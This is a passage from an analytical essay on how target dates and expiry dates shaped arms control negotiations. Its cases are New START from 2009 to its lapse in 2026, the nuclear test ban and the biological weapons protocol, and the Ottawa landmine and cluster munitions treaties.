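In October 2009 the Norwegian Nobel Committee awarded Obama the Peace Prize, citing his vision of a world without nuclear weapons. He was to collect it in Oslo on 10 December, five days after START expired. Brookings' *Russian Arms Control Gambit May Have Backfired* (2009), published between those two dates, suggested that the prize had delayed the treaty. On this account, Russian officials assumed that Obama wanted a treaty in hand to answer critics who called the award premature. Expecting last-minute concessions, the Russian military hardened its position on verification. The Pentagon responded in kind, and the talks continued past START's expiry.

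Kyl had warned of this two weeks earlier, urging the administration not to negotiate against an "artificial deadline". Joe Cirincione, president of a fund that supports disarmament work, told the Washington Post that the Russians "thought Obama would cave", according to Ploughshares' *Disappointment over START Treaty delays*. The following March, Dmitri Trenin, who headed the Carnegie Moscow Center, made the broader claim that Russian leaders believed they could extract concessions because Obama needed the treaty more in the short term, according to New York Times coverage reproduced by the blog cakra401 (2010). Obama's side did look eager. Officials had tried to arrange a signing during the Oslo trip, and the Czech government had offered to host one, according to The Moscow Times' *START Pact Expires as Negotiators Press On*.

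None of these people knew what was happening inside the Kremlin, and participants later explained the trouble differently. In an interview with the Carnegie Council (2021), Gottemoeller traced it to Vladimir Putin, then prime minister. She had heard that he walked into a meeting of Russia's National Security Council in November 2009 and struck out the open issues on the decision sheet one by one. A couple of weeks later, she said, he attacked the negotiations in a speech in Vladivostok, and the Russian news agencies took the story down overnight, which she attributed to Medvedev.

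The first part of that account is hearsay, and the second fits poorly with reports from the time. Collina dated Putin's Vladivostok remarks to 29 December and noted that Russian media covered them widely. Putin proposed trading data on Russian missiles for data on American missile defences, and Pikayev, working from the Russian government's transcript, found that he also supported having some arms control rules. Gottemoeller may have been remembering another speech, or remembering this one as harsher than it was. In either version, Putin objected to how the treaty treated missile defence, which was unrelated to Oslo.

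In NTI's *Risky Business*, she also gave a more ordinary reason for the delay, which was that the administration had not understood how long the inspection protocol would take. The timing supports her. If the Russians were holding out only because of the prize, they had little reason to continue after 10 December, or at least after Copenhagen, but they kept pressing about missile defence until March.

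This weakens Trenin's broader claim less than the Brookings one. Moscow quite likely thought Obama was in more of a hurry and bargained accordingly, and the episode remains the clearest example of a date giving leverage to the side under less pressure to meet it. But the leverage seems to have gained Russia very little. Holding out works only if the other side yields, as in the worked example in the previous section, and Obama had a strong reason not to, because a concession made for the sake of a signing ceremony might have lost him the treaty in the Senate. He needed 67 votes there, and 41 senators signed a letter that December opposing further cuts without a programme to modernise American warheads.

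### Whether the dates helped

Gottemoeller believed the expiry date had helped. She called the early pressure "absolutely vital for the ultimate success" of the treaty, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Negotiating with Russia and the Art of the Nuclear Arms Deal*. The talks took about a year, compared with nine for START, but they were faster partly because the presidents had limited them to strategic offensive weapons and partly because the negotiators could work from START's text.

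As the expiry approached, she also suggested that, to finish on time, the presidents sign the treaty and its main verification rules and leave the detailed technical annexes for a later agreement. Linton Brooks, the last chief American negotiator of the original START, described the idea with surprise in *How to Succeed at Arms Control Despite Tough Odds* (2021). He recalled that Cold War conservatives had made the presidents sign each of START's seven verification annexes separately, so that nobody could treat verification as secondary. The White House rejected her proposal, accepting a late treaty rather than one without the annexes. That choice also makes it seem unlikely that the president was desperate for something to sign.

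New START therefore ended at step 3 of the scale, with the disputed verification rules settled. The two sides still disagreed about missile defence. At the signing, Medvedev said Russia would watch what happened to it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Obama, Medvedev sign nuclear arms treaty*.

Two upcoming events may have helped conclude the talks: Obama's Nuclear Security Summit in April 2010 and the review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in May. Pikayev had named both as the new targets in January. Unlike Oslo, they could have embarrassed both governments, because states without nuclear weapons were accusing them of neglecting their duty to disarm.

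A summit could also weaken an agreement. In May 1972 Richard Nixon went to Moscow to sign the results of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), which had begun in November 1969. These were a treaty limiting missile defences and a five-year Interim Agreement that froze each side's missile launchers at their existing, high numbers. Several points in the Interim Agreement were still open when Nixon landed on 22 May. His adviser Henry Kissinger and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, settled the remaining questions about submarine missiles and silo sizes in the Kremlin, while the delegations, who knew the subject best, finished the drafting in Helsinki. The leaders signed on 26 May. The two sides had not agreed on what counted as a "heavy" missile, so the United States recorded its own definition in a statement that did not bind the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union later deployed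 the SS-19, which was much larger than the missile it replaced, and American critics complained that it had exploited the gap. More time might not have closed the gap, since Soviet engineers were already designing the SS-19, but the summit left no time to try.

### The 2021 extension

New START had a ten-year term, due to expire on 5 February 2021, and allowed one extension of up to five years. During 2020 the first Trump administration tried and failed to bring China into the talks, while American and Russian working groups negotiated in the summer and early autumn. According to Sokov (2025), in *Lessons Learned and Not Learned from Cold War Arms Control Negotiations*, they came close to a deal. Joe Biden took office with sixteen days left and agreed with Putin to extend the treaty for the full five years.

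Extending New START was a much easier decision than the one in 2009. The text already existed, the Senate had approved it, and both presidents preferred its limits to none. The main objection was that Biden had asked for nothing in return, a complaint that Eric Edelman, a former Pentagon official, discussed in a 2021 brief for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments. Some experts had wanted a shorter extension that depended on Russia negotiating in good faith about weapons outside the treaty, such as short-range nuclear arms. The Senate Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, said that Biden had given up the extension "for free".

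A threat to let the treaty lapse would have been hard to make credible in sixteen days, especially from a president who wanted to keep it. But the critics were right to worry about what would happen next. Gottemoeller warned in October 2021 that work on a successor had to begin at once for it to be ready by 2026, because limits on warheads themselves would need untried kinds of inspection. Working groups met in December 2021 and January 2022 and made a promising start, by Sokov's account. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States declined to resume the talks. It reversed its position in 2023, but Russia then refused, so the two governments negotiated for only about two months of the five-year extension. Russia had also suspended its participation in New START that February, although it said it would respect the limits.

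### The 2026 lapse

The United States and Russia could not extend New START again, because the treaty allowed only one extension and they had used it in 2021. On 22 September 2025 Putin proposed a less formal arrangement, in which Russia would observe the limits of 1,550 warheads and 700 deployed launchers for one more year if the United States acted "in a similar spirit" (Liang 2025, *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension*). The offer did not include inspections. Putin added that the arrangement would fail if the United States upset the balance, and he mentioned preparations to put missile interceptors in space.

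Donald Trump first called Putin's offer to extend New START's deployment limits for one year a good idea. By January he said "If it expires, it expires" and promised a better agreement with more countries (Arms Control Association, *Trump on New START*, 2026). On the eve of the expiry, the Russian foreign ministry said it had received no formal reply. The Kremlin confirmed that the two sides had discussed the reported six-month understanding in Abu Dhabi, but American officials did not confirm this (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, 2026). On 5 February, the day the treaty lapsed, Trump rejected Putin's offer and called for a new treaty (Antonov, Trevelyan and Landay, *Trump rejects Putin offer of one-year extension of New START deployment limits*, 2026).

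The United States objected to New START's scope. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, told the Conference on Disarmament that the treaty left out Russia's larger stock of short-range weapons and did nothing about China's growing arsenal. China had an estimated 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia had about 4,000 each, and it refused to join talks until those two countries made deep cuts.

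Gottemoeller (2026), in *New START ends. But a one-year extension could bring many benefits*, accepted that these were real problems but still thought the refusal was a mistake. She argued that the United States could have spent the year preparing for China's build-up while Russia was not free to quickly add warheads to its missiles. Her argument is strong if Russia would otherwise have done so. But Putin had not made his restraint conditional on a signed agreement, or even on an American announcement. Six days after the treaty lapsed, his foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said Russia would keep to the limits as long as the United States did. Washington could therefore turn down the offer and still get most of its benefits, at least for a while.

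In both 2021 and 2026, the governments knew exactly when the treaty would end, and the decision came at the last moment. The American president in 2021 thought a lapse would be worse than the terms available, while his successor in 2026 did not. Their different judgments probably explain more of the difference in outcome than the expiry date does.

### Talks since the lapse

Nobody has set a target date for a successor. In July 2026 Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, said that the United States had not officially announced any increase in warheads but had confirmed that it was ready to deploy more and to convert some aircraft back to nuclear use, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Гатилов* (2026). *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026; roughly, "How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good"), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reported that six months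 after the treaty expired, Washington was declining to hold talks under current conditions. In September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, warned that any negotiation would require experts and take a long time, according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*.

Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the first summit of the three countries' leaders. They agreed to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but their statement gave no time frame and did not mention treaty negotiations, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin acknowledged afterwards that the statement set no ambitious goals. The only hint of movement was that Xi's remarks did not repeat China's usual condition that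 the other two make deep cuts first, as the Arms Control Association noted in *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Trump told Fox News that morning that the Chinese had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons if they stopped building, which he said would be hard.

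## Treaties with a target year: the nuclear test ban and the biological weapons protocol

START had a fixed expiry date. Two larger negotiations of the 1990s did not, so governments set target years of 1996 for a ban on all nuclear test explosions and 2001 for a protocol (a supplementary treaty) to check compliance with the 1972 ban on biological weapons. Delegations negotiated both in Geneva under a consensus rule. The UN General Assembly adopted the test ban in September 1996. The protocol talks collapsed in July 2001, and no binding agreement has been reached in its place.

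### Where the 1996 date came from

The Conference on Disarmament began negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) in January 1994, under a mandate that set no date for finishing. Johnson (2009), in *Unfinished Business*, traced the target date to an American law of October 1992, in which Congress ordered a nine-month pause in US nuclear tests and set September 1996 as the target for a treaty. The law also barred US tests after that month unless another country tested. If the talks failed, the United States would therefore still be restrained, without a treaty to restrain other countries.

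Other governments took up the date in 1995. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) required its members to decide that year whether to extend it, which gave the states without nuclear weapons some leverage. The members extended it indefinitely and, in a companion decision, committed themselves to completing a test ban "no later than 1996". That December the General Assembly, with India joining the consensus, called for a treaty in 1996, according to *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), a report by ACRONYM, a British disarmament group that followed the talks.

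The nuclear powers could now plan their last tests around the target date. France resumed testing in September 1995 and stopped the following January. China conducted its last test on 29 July 1996, the day the negotiators returned for their final session.

The French tests helped the negotiations. Until then the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) had each wanted an exception, such as very small explosions, safety tests or blasts for civil engineering, and they could not agree on a common one. In August 1995 the United States and France both backed a ban on nuclear explosions of any yield. Johnson credits the boycotts and demonstrations against France, along with advice from scientists inside and outside government. She had earlier coordinated Greenpeace's test-ban campaign, so she may overstate the protesters' influence. Whatever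 the cause, the biggest dispute about what to ban was largely over before the target year began.

### The final eight months

When the talks resumed in January 1996, the draft still contained some 1,200 brackets around disputed wording. The new chairman, the Dutch ambassador Jaap Ramaker, gradually moved the delegations away from it. Iran and Australia each offered a clean draft treaty in February, despite a Chinese warning against artificial urgency. Ramaker circulated an outline in March that kept many of the brackets, then a complete text of his own on 28 May. India, Pakistan, Russia and China had protested when he announced that text, but nobody called it premature once it appeared, because delegations knew the date the General Assembly had set.

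Most of the Conference's members had little part in the bargaining after that. Ramaker took the hardest questions to a group of 16 states, while the five nuclear powers argued about inspections among themselves, according to Johnson.

Two of their disputes ended in compromises that a distant date might not have produced. China wanted to keep the right to conduct nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes. Canada suggested that a future review conference could consider allowing them, but both that conference and a second one would have to agree unanimously. ACRONYM explained that China could accept this because it kept the subject open, and the other countries could accept it because the explosions were unlikely to be approved. The other dispute was over how many members of the treaty's 51-seat Executive Council would have to approve an on-site inspection. The United States wanted a simple majority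 (26) and China wanted two-thirds (34), and in August they settled on 30.

In July, 13 non-aligned countries submitted stronger language on nuclear disarmament but learned that the negotiations were over. India was furious because the United States had endorsed Ramaker's June text as it stood to prevent further bargaining, then reopened it for China, whose signature it needed.

### India's veto and the way round it

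On 20 June India's ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, had said that India would not sign unless the treaty dealt with the nuclear powers' disarmament. She indicated that India would still let the others go ahead if the treaty did not depend on Indian ratification, but the June text made it do so. When Ramaker asked for consensus on the final version of 14 August, India refused. It then stopped the negotiating committee from attaching the text to its report and, with Iran's help, stopped the Conference from sending the report to the General Assembly even without the text.

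*30 years later* (2026), an article by IPPNW, an international doctors' group that opposes nuclear weapons, points out that the Conference had normally adopted the disarmament treaties it negotiated. This time it could do nothing more. On 22 August Australia announced that it would take the text to the Assembly as a resolution with 50 co-sponsors. The Assembly decides by vote, and the Conference's rules could not stop a UN member from proposing a resolution there.

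India or Iran could still have reopened the text by proposing amendments. By 9 September Australia had 127 co-sponsors, more than two-thirds of the UN's 185 members, and nobody proposed an amendment. The Assembly adopted the treaty the next day by 158 votes to 3, with India, Bhutan and Libya against and 5 abstentions. The treaty opened for signature on 24 September, in the month Congress had chosen four years earlier.

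This change of forum was more limited than the one behind the landmine treaty, which governments negotiated entirely outside UN forums. Here the Conference had done all the negotiating, and the Assembly only had to vote. The method required a finished text and the support of the major powers, and Australia had both in 1996. But Australia could not improve the text, because Britain, Russia and China insisted on the clause India most disliked, and removing it would have risked their support. India could no longer block the treaty's adoption, but it could still block its entry into force.

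### The rule naming 44 states

Under Article XIV, the treaty enters into force 180 days after all the states listed in an annex have ratified it, according to the text quoted by ThePrint, an Indian news site. The annex names the 44 members of the Conference that had nuclear power or research reactors, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*. This criterion included India, Pakistan and Israel, which had nuclear weapons programmes outside the NPT, without calling them nuclear powers. Earlier treaties had much less demanding conditions for entry into force.

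| Treaty | Ratifications required | Wait after opening for signature |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) | 3 named states | Under three months |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 3 named states and any 40 others | 20 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Any 65 states | Just over four years |
| CTBT (1996) | 44 named states | Not in force after 30 years |

Johnson describes several alternatives that delegations put forward. Sweden proposed 40 ratifications, including all five nuclear powers. Australia and Indonesia suggested any 60, and Japan any 30. The United States proposed a conference at which, after two years, the states that had ratified could waive the remaining conditions. Britain, Russia and China wanted India, Pakistan and Israel bound from the start, because they thought a test ban without those three would do little to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

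In 30 months the delegations did little more than list these options. Many diplomats had worked on the Chemical Weapons Convention, where the entry-into-force clause was settled at the end, and they expected the same to happen again. On 20 June Ramaker offered a four-stage formula designed to avoid a permanent Indian veto, which Britain and Russia rejected immediately. Eight days later the text named the 44 states. The United States and France would have preferred something looser, but the Americans were focused on inspections. In July Ghose said that if countries insisted on including India, "then those countries did not want the Treaty to enter into force".

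Nine of the 44 required ratifications are still missing. CTBTO (2025), the treaty's monitoring organisation, lists China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States, which have signed but have no ratification in effect, and India, North Korea and Pakistan, which have not signed. Other states have continued to ratify, and Tonga became the 179th in July 2026, according to CTBTO's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026). But the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. In October 2025 Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear tests. His energy secretary quickly denied any such plan, and the United States had conducted no tests by the following September, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

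The monitoring network already operates. When North Korea first tested a weapon in 2006, 20 stations detected it, although the network was only about 60% complete. However, the organisation cannot send inspectors to a suspected test site until the treaty is in force.

### The biological weapons protocol

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Johnson notes that the United States and the Soviet Union pushed it through without any system of verification. The Soviet Union then ran a large secret weapons programme in breach of it. After the Cold War, many members wanted to add verification. In September 1994 a special conference created a negotiating body, the Ad Hoc Group, which began work the following January under the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth. In late 1996 the convention's members set the group a target of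 finishing before their next review conference, in late 2001.

The draft protocol would have required states to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories. Inspectors would have visited a random selection of them, and a member could have asked for an investigation of a suspected violation. Delegations disagreed about how intrusive the visits should be and about export controls on biological equipment, which several developing countries wanted Western governments to drop. At the end of March 2001, with eight months left, Tóth issued a "composite text", as Ramaker had, with his own compromises in place of the disputed passages.

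On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not support the text and that no amount of redrafting would change this. The United States argued that inspections would seldom catch cheating, because the equipment that makes vaccines can also make weapons. It added that visits could expose American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets, and that the protocol might weaken export controls. Supporters replied that inspections only had to make cheating riskier than it was without them. Several European governments with large drug industries had been willing to work from Tóth's text.

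Some delegates wanted to carry on without the United States, but the group stopped because it worked by consensus, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). The review conference opened in November 2001, and on its last day the United States proposed ending the group's mandate. Delegates suspended the conference for a year to keep it from ending in failure. When they met again in 2002, they agreed to hold annual meetings to discuss the convention, but not to negotiate anything binding.

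### The working group that was due to finish in 2025

Members did not formally return to verification until their review conference of December 2022, which created a new working group to recommend ways of strengthening the convention in seven areas, including compliance and verification. According to CBW Events, the conference encouraged the group to finish, "if possible", before the end of 2025, the convention's fiftieth year in force.

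The group missed its target date. By the last day of its December 2025 session, delegates had reached only page 21 of the chairman's 29-page draft and had agreed on about half of the draft. Iran kept reopening points on which no other delegation had supported it. The only immediate consequence of missing the date was another session, which the chairman, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, announced for February.

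Agreement then came much faster. By the end of the February session, delegates had agreed, at least provisionally, on about 75% of the text (CBW Events, *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections*, 2026). By late August the figure was 93.5% (CBW Events, *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections*, 2026). The December count seems to have left out provisional agreement, so part of the early rise comes from a change in what was counted. Meyer also warned in February that the remaining text might be the hardest to agree on.

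Still, the speed fits the deadline effect. The 2025 date was a target, and delegates could schedule another session if they missed it. But the group has now used 55 of the 60 working days the review conference gave it, and its mandate expires after a final session from 7 to 11 December 2026. All the members will meet from 14 to 16 December and set the dates of the 2027 review conference, which is due to receive the group's recommendations.

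Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, said in August that without an agreement the whole process "risks imploding". Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, doubted that members would pay for another four years of talks if this round failed. He also heard individual delegates wonder whether another forum might work better, and thought the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons, would be an obvious choice. He noted that final compromises come only when time is very short, but some talks have failed because too much was left for the last days.

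NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* describes transfers of biological materials and technology as one of the most contested subjects in August, much as in 2001. States also disagree about whether every verification measure must be legally binding and whether the annual meeting of members may take decisions between review conferences. If the group agrees in December, it will be less than a year late, which is step 3 on the scale, but it will have produced much less than the Ad Hoc Group attempted. The draft would create one body for scientific advice and another for international cooperation, but on verification it mainly lists subjects for further discussion.

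### Why the test ban finished and the protocol did not

Both negotiations had a target date, a consensus rule and a chairman who replaced a bracketed draft with his own text a few months before the end. In both, one state then refused to accept the result. The refusal ended the protocol but delayed the test ban by only a few weeks, mostly because of which state refused. India could block the Conference, but all five nuclear powers wanted the test ban. The United States opposed the protocol in 2001. The Assembly could in principle have voted on the protocol too, but an inspection system that left out the world's largest biotechnology industry would have been worth much less, and Tóth's text had never won general support. Some governments may also have been content to let the Americans take the blame. Johnson calls this tactic "slipstreaming", although it is hard to prove in any particular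 case.

The United States also had less to lose if the protocol talks failed. Its own law would still have stopped it from testing if the test-ban talks had failed, whereas without a protocol the convention would remain in force and American laboratories would receive no inspectors. In the terms of the earlier worked example, the Bush administration preferred its disagreement outcome to the deal on offer, and no deadline can produce agreement in that case.

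Confidence in verification explains part of that preference. A nuclear explosion sends out seismic waves and radioactive gases that instruments in other countries can detect, and scientists had been studying seismic monitoring for the Conference since the 1970s. Biological weapons leave no such signal, and a small laboratory can produce them. But technical evidence about detection did not settle how much detection a government would demand. Republican senators opposed the test ban in 1999 partly because they thought adversaries could cheat undetected, even though the treaty included one of the most elaborate monitoring systems in any arms treaty.

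The change of government mattered as well. The test-ban talks took less than three years, all under Bill Clinton. The Ad Hoc Group's talks lasted nearly seven and spanned two American presidential elections. The protocol's composite text appeared ten weeks after George W. Bush took office, and his administration reviewed it and decided against it. A target date before Clinton left office would probably have improved the protocol's chances without assuring them. Clinton had publicly called for a biological inspection system in 1998, but his officials were divided, and Mahley had been expressing American reservations under him too.

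The contribution of the dates themselves is harder to judge. Johnson thinks the 1996 date drove the talks forward and made petty delaying tactics more difficult, and the sequence of Ramaker's drafts supports her view. She also gives a counterexample, a proposed ban on producing nuclear explosive material. The 1995 NPT conference that set the date for the test ban also asked for the "early conclusion" of this ban, and UN resolutions later called for it within five years, but negotiations had not begun more than a decade after the conference. In these cases, a target date helped states that already wanted to finish a treaty but did not start talks that some states did not want.

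### Whether the test ban paid for its date with its legal force

The success of 1996 looks weaker in 2026. Critics can say that the negotiators met their date by accepting a clause that has kept the treaty from entering into force. Johnson makes a version of this argument, writing that delegations neglected entry into force until the final year and then ran out of time, because practically everyone had come to treat a target date as a deadline. In her account, the governments that might have resisted the list of 44 noticed the danger too late.

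The rejected alternatives offer a way to test this. Under Sweden's formula the treaty would still not be in force, since it required all five nuclear powers to ratify and the United States and China have not. The American waiver also depended on the five, so it would have failed too. Only a simple number of ratifications, such as Japan's 30 or Australia's 60, would have brought the treaty into force, but the nuclear powers all regarded their own ratifications as a minimum condition. Another six months might have taken India off the list of required states, but to get a treaty in force, the other states would have had to change the minds of all five nuclear powers, and nothing in 30 months of talks suggests that they were close to doing so.

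Delay would also have been risky. India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and the party that would reject the treaty already controlled the US Senate. If parts of the text had still been in dispute in 1998, it might never have been finished. The deadline probably left the treaty with a worse entry-into-force clause, but the nuclear powers' own demands explain most of its failure to take effect. The test ban counts as step 1 on the scale because the negotiators settled the disputes over scope and inspection on time, and the scale leaves out ratification.

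Johnson reasonably replies that a treaty already in force attracts hold-outs. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed only 65 ratifications to take effect, and the Clinton administration won over the Senate in April 1997 partly by warning that the United States would be shut out of important posts if the convention took effect without it. Supporters of the test ban could not make that argument, because the treaty could not take effect without the United States.

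The treaty has had some influence even though it is not in force. North Korea is the only country that has exploded a nuclear device this century, but the five older nuclear powers had already stopped testing when the treaty opened for signature, so their restraint may owe as much to their own decisions as to the treaty. That restraint is now less secure. In August 2026 the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned that any new test could set off others (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). Because the treaty is not in force, Russia broke no obligation by revoking its ratification, and the United States is bound only by a signatory's duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose.

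## Deadlines without the major powers: landmines and cluster munitions

Few governments wanted a biological weapons protocol without the United States, but the governments behind the 1997 landmine treaty and the 2008 cluster munitions treaty were willing to go ahead without the major powers. They met both target dates, though most of the largest producers and users of these weapons never joined.

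### The Ottawa process

In May 1996 the members of the CCW finished revising its rules on landmines, but because they worked by consensus, they agreed only on modest new limits. Canada then invited governments that wanted to eliminate the weapon to a conference in Ottawa from 3 to 5 October. Fifty countries took part and 24 observed, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Anti-Personnel Mines around the World*. Of those present, 48 agreed to a declaration calling for a binding ban at the earliest possible date, according to the Humanitarian Practice Network's *The Ottawa Conference On Anti-Personnel Mines*.

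The declaration gave no year, but at the closing session Axworthy issued a challenge to sign a treaty in December 1997. Many of the officials in the room criticised the 14-month timetable, according to *The Ottawa Process*, an essay on the campaign's lessons for non-governmental organisations.

Austria circulated three complete drafts in about six months, and a conference in Brussels in late June 1997 opened the way to formal negotiations. The United States and others also wanted the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva to take up landmines, but its members spent the spring and summer blocking one another over whether to do so. Velin (1997) reported in *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process* that, according to sources close to Canada, Ottawa wanted this deadlock to last until its own treaty was finished. A second set of talks, with no deadline and a consensus rule, would have given reluctant governments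 a reason to wait.

The final negotiations began in Oslo on 1 September, with 90 full participants and 32 observers. Delegations proposed at least 57 amendments. The rules allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority, but the South African chairman, Jacob Selebi, never called a vote. He and his deputies only had to judge where most delegations stood. They finished the text on 18 September, a day before the conference was due to end.

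Verification caused some of the worst arguments. Germany wanted something close to real inspections, while Mexico opposed them as impractical and wrong in principle. Under the compromise, a member can ask another to explain suspicious conduct, and a majority of members can send a fact-finding mission for up to 14 days. One senior official told Velin that such a loose system set a bad precedent. The delegations settled the question instead of postponing it, so the treaty belongs at step 1 of the scale, though a strict critic might put it at step 2.

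### What the United States asked for

The United States joined the talks only on 18 August 1997, two weeks before the Oslo conference, according to Leklem's *U.S. To Join 'Ottawa Process'; Will Seek Changes to Treaty*. It wanted to keep its mines along the border between the two Koreas, have nine years to phase out the rest, and have the right to withdraw from the treaty if attacked.

The United States also wanted to keep a weapon that scattered anti-tank and anti-personnel mines together. The draft treaty allowed anti-tank mines with devices that explode when someone tampers with them, so American negotiators proposed counting an anti-personnel mine "near" an anti-tank mine as such a device. One negotiator compared this to "painting the word 'dog' on the side of a cow". Still, President Bill Clinton made a fair complaint in the White House's *Remarks by the President on Land Mines* (1997)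 that the treaty permitted other countries' anti-tank systems but not the American one.

Australia, Germany and Spain were willing to support some of these requests, but the African states were not. They made up about a third of the participants, enough to deny the United States a two-thirds majority. Delegates also reasoned that China and Russia would not sign a clear ban, so weakening the text would bring in only one major power. The Canadian prime minister, Jean Chrétien, telephoned Clinton to discuss dropping every American demand except a long delay. Campaigners denounced the idea, and the United States withdrew from the conference rather than lose a vote.

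The Americans had less than five weeks between joining the talks and leaving them, and Clinton said the Joint Chiefs of Staff had changed their position three times to move closer to other countries. But even if the treaty had included the nine-year delay, the United States would probably have had the same objection at the end of it. Clinton ordered the Pentagon to find alternatives to anti-personnel mines by 2003, and by 2006 in Korea. In 2014 the Obama administration was still looking for a solution for Korea, according to the Stimson Center.

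In September, estimates of how many states would sign ranged from 70 to more than 100. In December, 122 signed, although Maresca (2009), in *A Global Ban on Landmines*, counted 121.

### Cluster munitions

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters many small bombs, some of which fail to explode and can kill people years later. In November 2006, CCW members could not agree to negotiate a ban, so Norway invited willing governments to Oslo. In February 2007, 46 of them pledged to conclude, by the end of 2008, a treaty prohibiting cluster munitions that "cause unacceptable harm to civilians". Johnson sees this wording as typical of the new humanitarian approach.

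The pledge did not specify which cluster munitions caused unacceptable harm, and this became a central dispute. After meetings in Lima, Vienna and Wellington, 107 states adopted a text in Dublin on 30 May 2008. It exempted weapons with fewer than ten bomblets if each bomblet could find and hit a single target and met several other conditions. It also let members join military operations with countries that still used cluster munitions, which mattered to America's NATO allies. These compromises settled the main disputes, so this treaty also counts as step 1.

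| | Landmines | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Founding pledge | October 1996, 48 states | February 2007, 46 states |
| Target date | Sign in December 1997 | Conclude in 2008 |
| Final text | 18 September 1997 | 30 May 2008 |
| Signature | 3 December 1997 | 3 December 2008 |
| Entry into force | 1 March 1999 | 1 August 2010 |
| Members in late 2026 | 162 | 112 |

CCW members, including the United States, Russia and China, began their own talks on cluster munitions. Those talks failed in November 2011, after about 50 states objected to a draft that would have banned outright only munitions made before 1980.

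### Why the dates held

The main reason was that states joined the Ottawa and Oslo processes because they accepted the goal. At the Oslo landmine conference, governments that only observed could not shape the text. Most governments that preferred no deal to the one on offer had excluded themselves. The two-thirds rule kept the rest from holding up the others, so the United States could only accept the majority's treaty or leave.

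Canada had invited the world's ministers to Ottawa for a signing ceremony in a particular week, so letting the date slip would have been embarrassing. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines and its coordinator, Jody Williams, won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 1997, which added publicity. Unlike Obama's prize in 2009, this one came after the negotiators had finished, so nobody could use it to extract concessions.

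Preparation also helped. Delegations had Austria's early draft to work from, and at least four delegations in Oslo (Australia, Austria, Canada and the Netherlands) included a campaigner from a non-governmental organisation. Some of these campaigners negotiated the article on mine clearance and help for victims on their governments' behalf.

The landmine and cluster munitions treaties are good evidence that a deadline can speed up talks among governments that already agree on the goal. Supporters of a landmine ban would probably have reached one eventually without Axworthy's challenge, but their own declaration had asked only for an agreement as soon as possible, and the talks in Geneva were deadlocked. The deadline probably did not change the minds of the governments that stayed away.

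### Who stayed out and who left

In late 2025, 31 states were outside the landmine treaty, including the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and both Koreas, according to *Landmine Monitor 2025* (ICBL-CMC, 2025), the annual report of the landmine and cluster munitions campaigns. The report lists 12 of them as developing, producing or acquiring anti-personnel mines, or not having ruled out doing so. The equivalent list for cluster munitions has 18 countries, all outside the cluster munitions treaty (Mines Action Canada, 2026).

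Five European members have since left the landmine treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their withdrawals in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed early in 2026 (Abramson, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, 2026). Poland's withdrawal was the last, taking effect on 20 February (Global Rift, *The Ottawa Treaty at 29*, 2026). All five cited the danger from Russia after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to start making mines. Lebanon joined in the meantime, so the treaty's membership fell by four, from 166 to 162.

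Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions treaty on 6 March 2025, the first country to do so. In a statement from the Cluster Munition Monitor (2025), campaigners said this decision had affected the landmine treaty and warned of a "domino effect". The timing fits, since later that month the Baltic and Polish ministers recommended leaving the landmine treaty. But Russia's invasion could have led to both decisions independently.

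Ukraine could not legally leave the landmine treaty while it was at war. A withdrawal takes effect six months after a state gives notice, or at the end of the war if the state is fighting one at that point. In July 2025 Ukraine instead announced that it was "suspending" the treaty, and the other members replied that the treaty did not permit this.

These exits are a delayed result of going ahead without Russia. The five governments gave much the same reason that Clinton had given for Korea, that they face a larger army the treaty does not bind. Finland had doubts from the beginning. It attended the Oslo conference only as an observer, asked there for much longer than three years to destroy its stockpile, and joined the treaty many years later.

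### Whether the treaties changed what outsiders did

Supporters argue that the treaties made the weapons shameful even for governments that never joined. The best evidence is the United States. After 1997 it used anti-personnel mines in only one isolated incident, in Afghanistan in 2002, produced no new ones, and transferred none until 2024, according to Abramson. It also paid for more mine clearance than any other country. In 2014 it adopted the mine treaty's main prohibitions everywhere except Korea.

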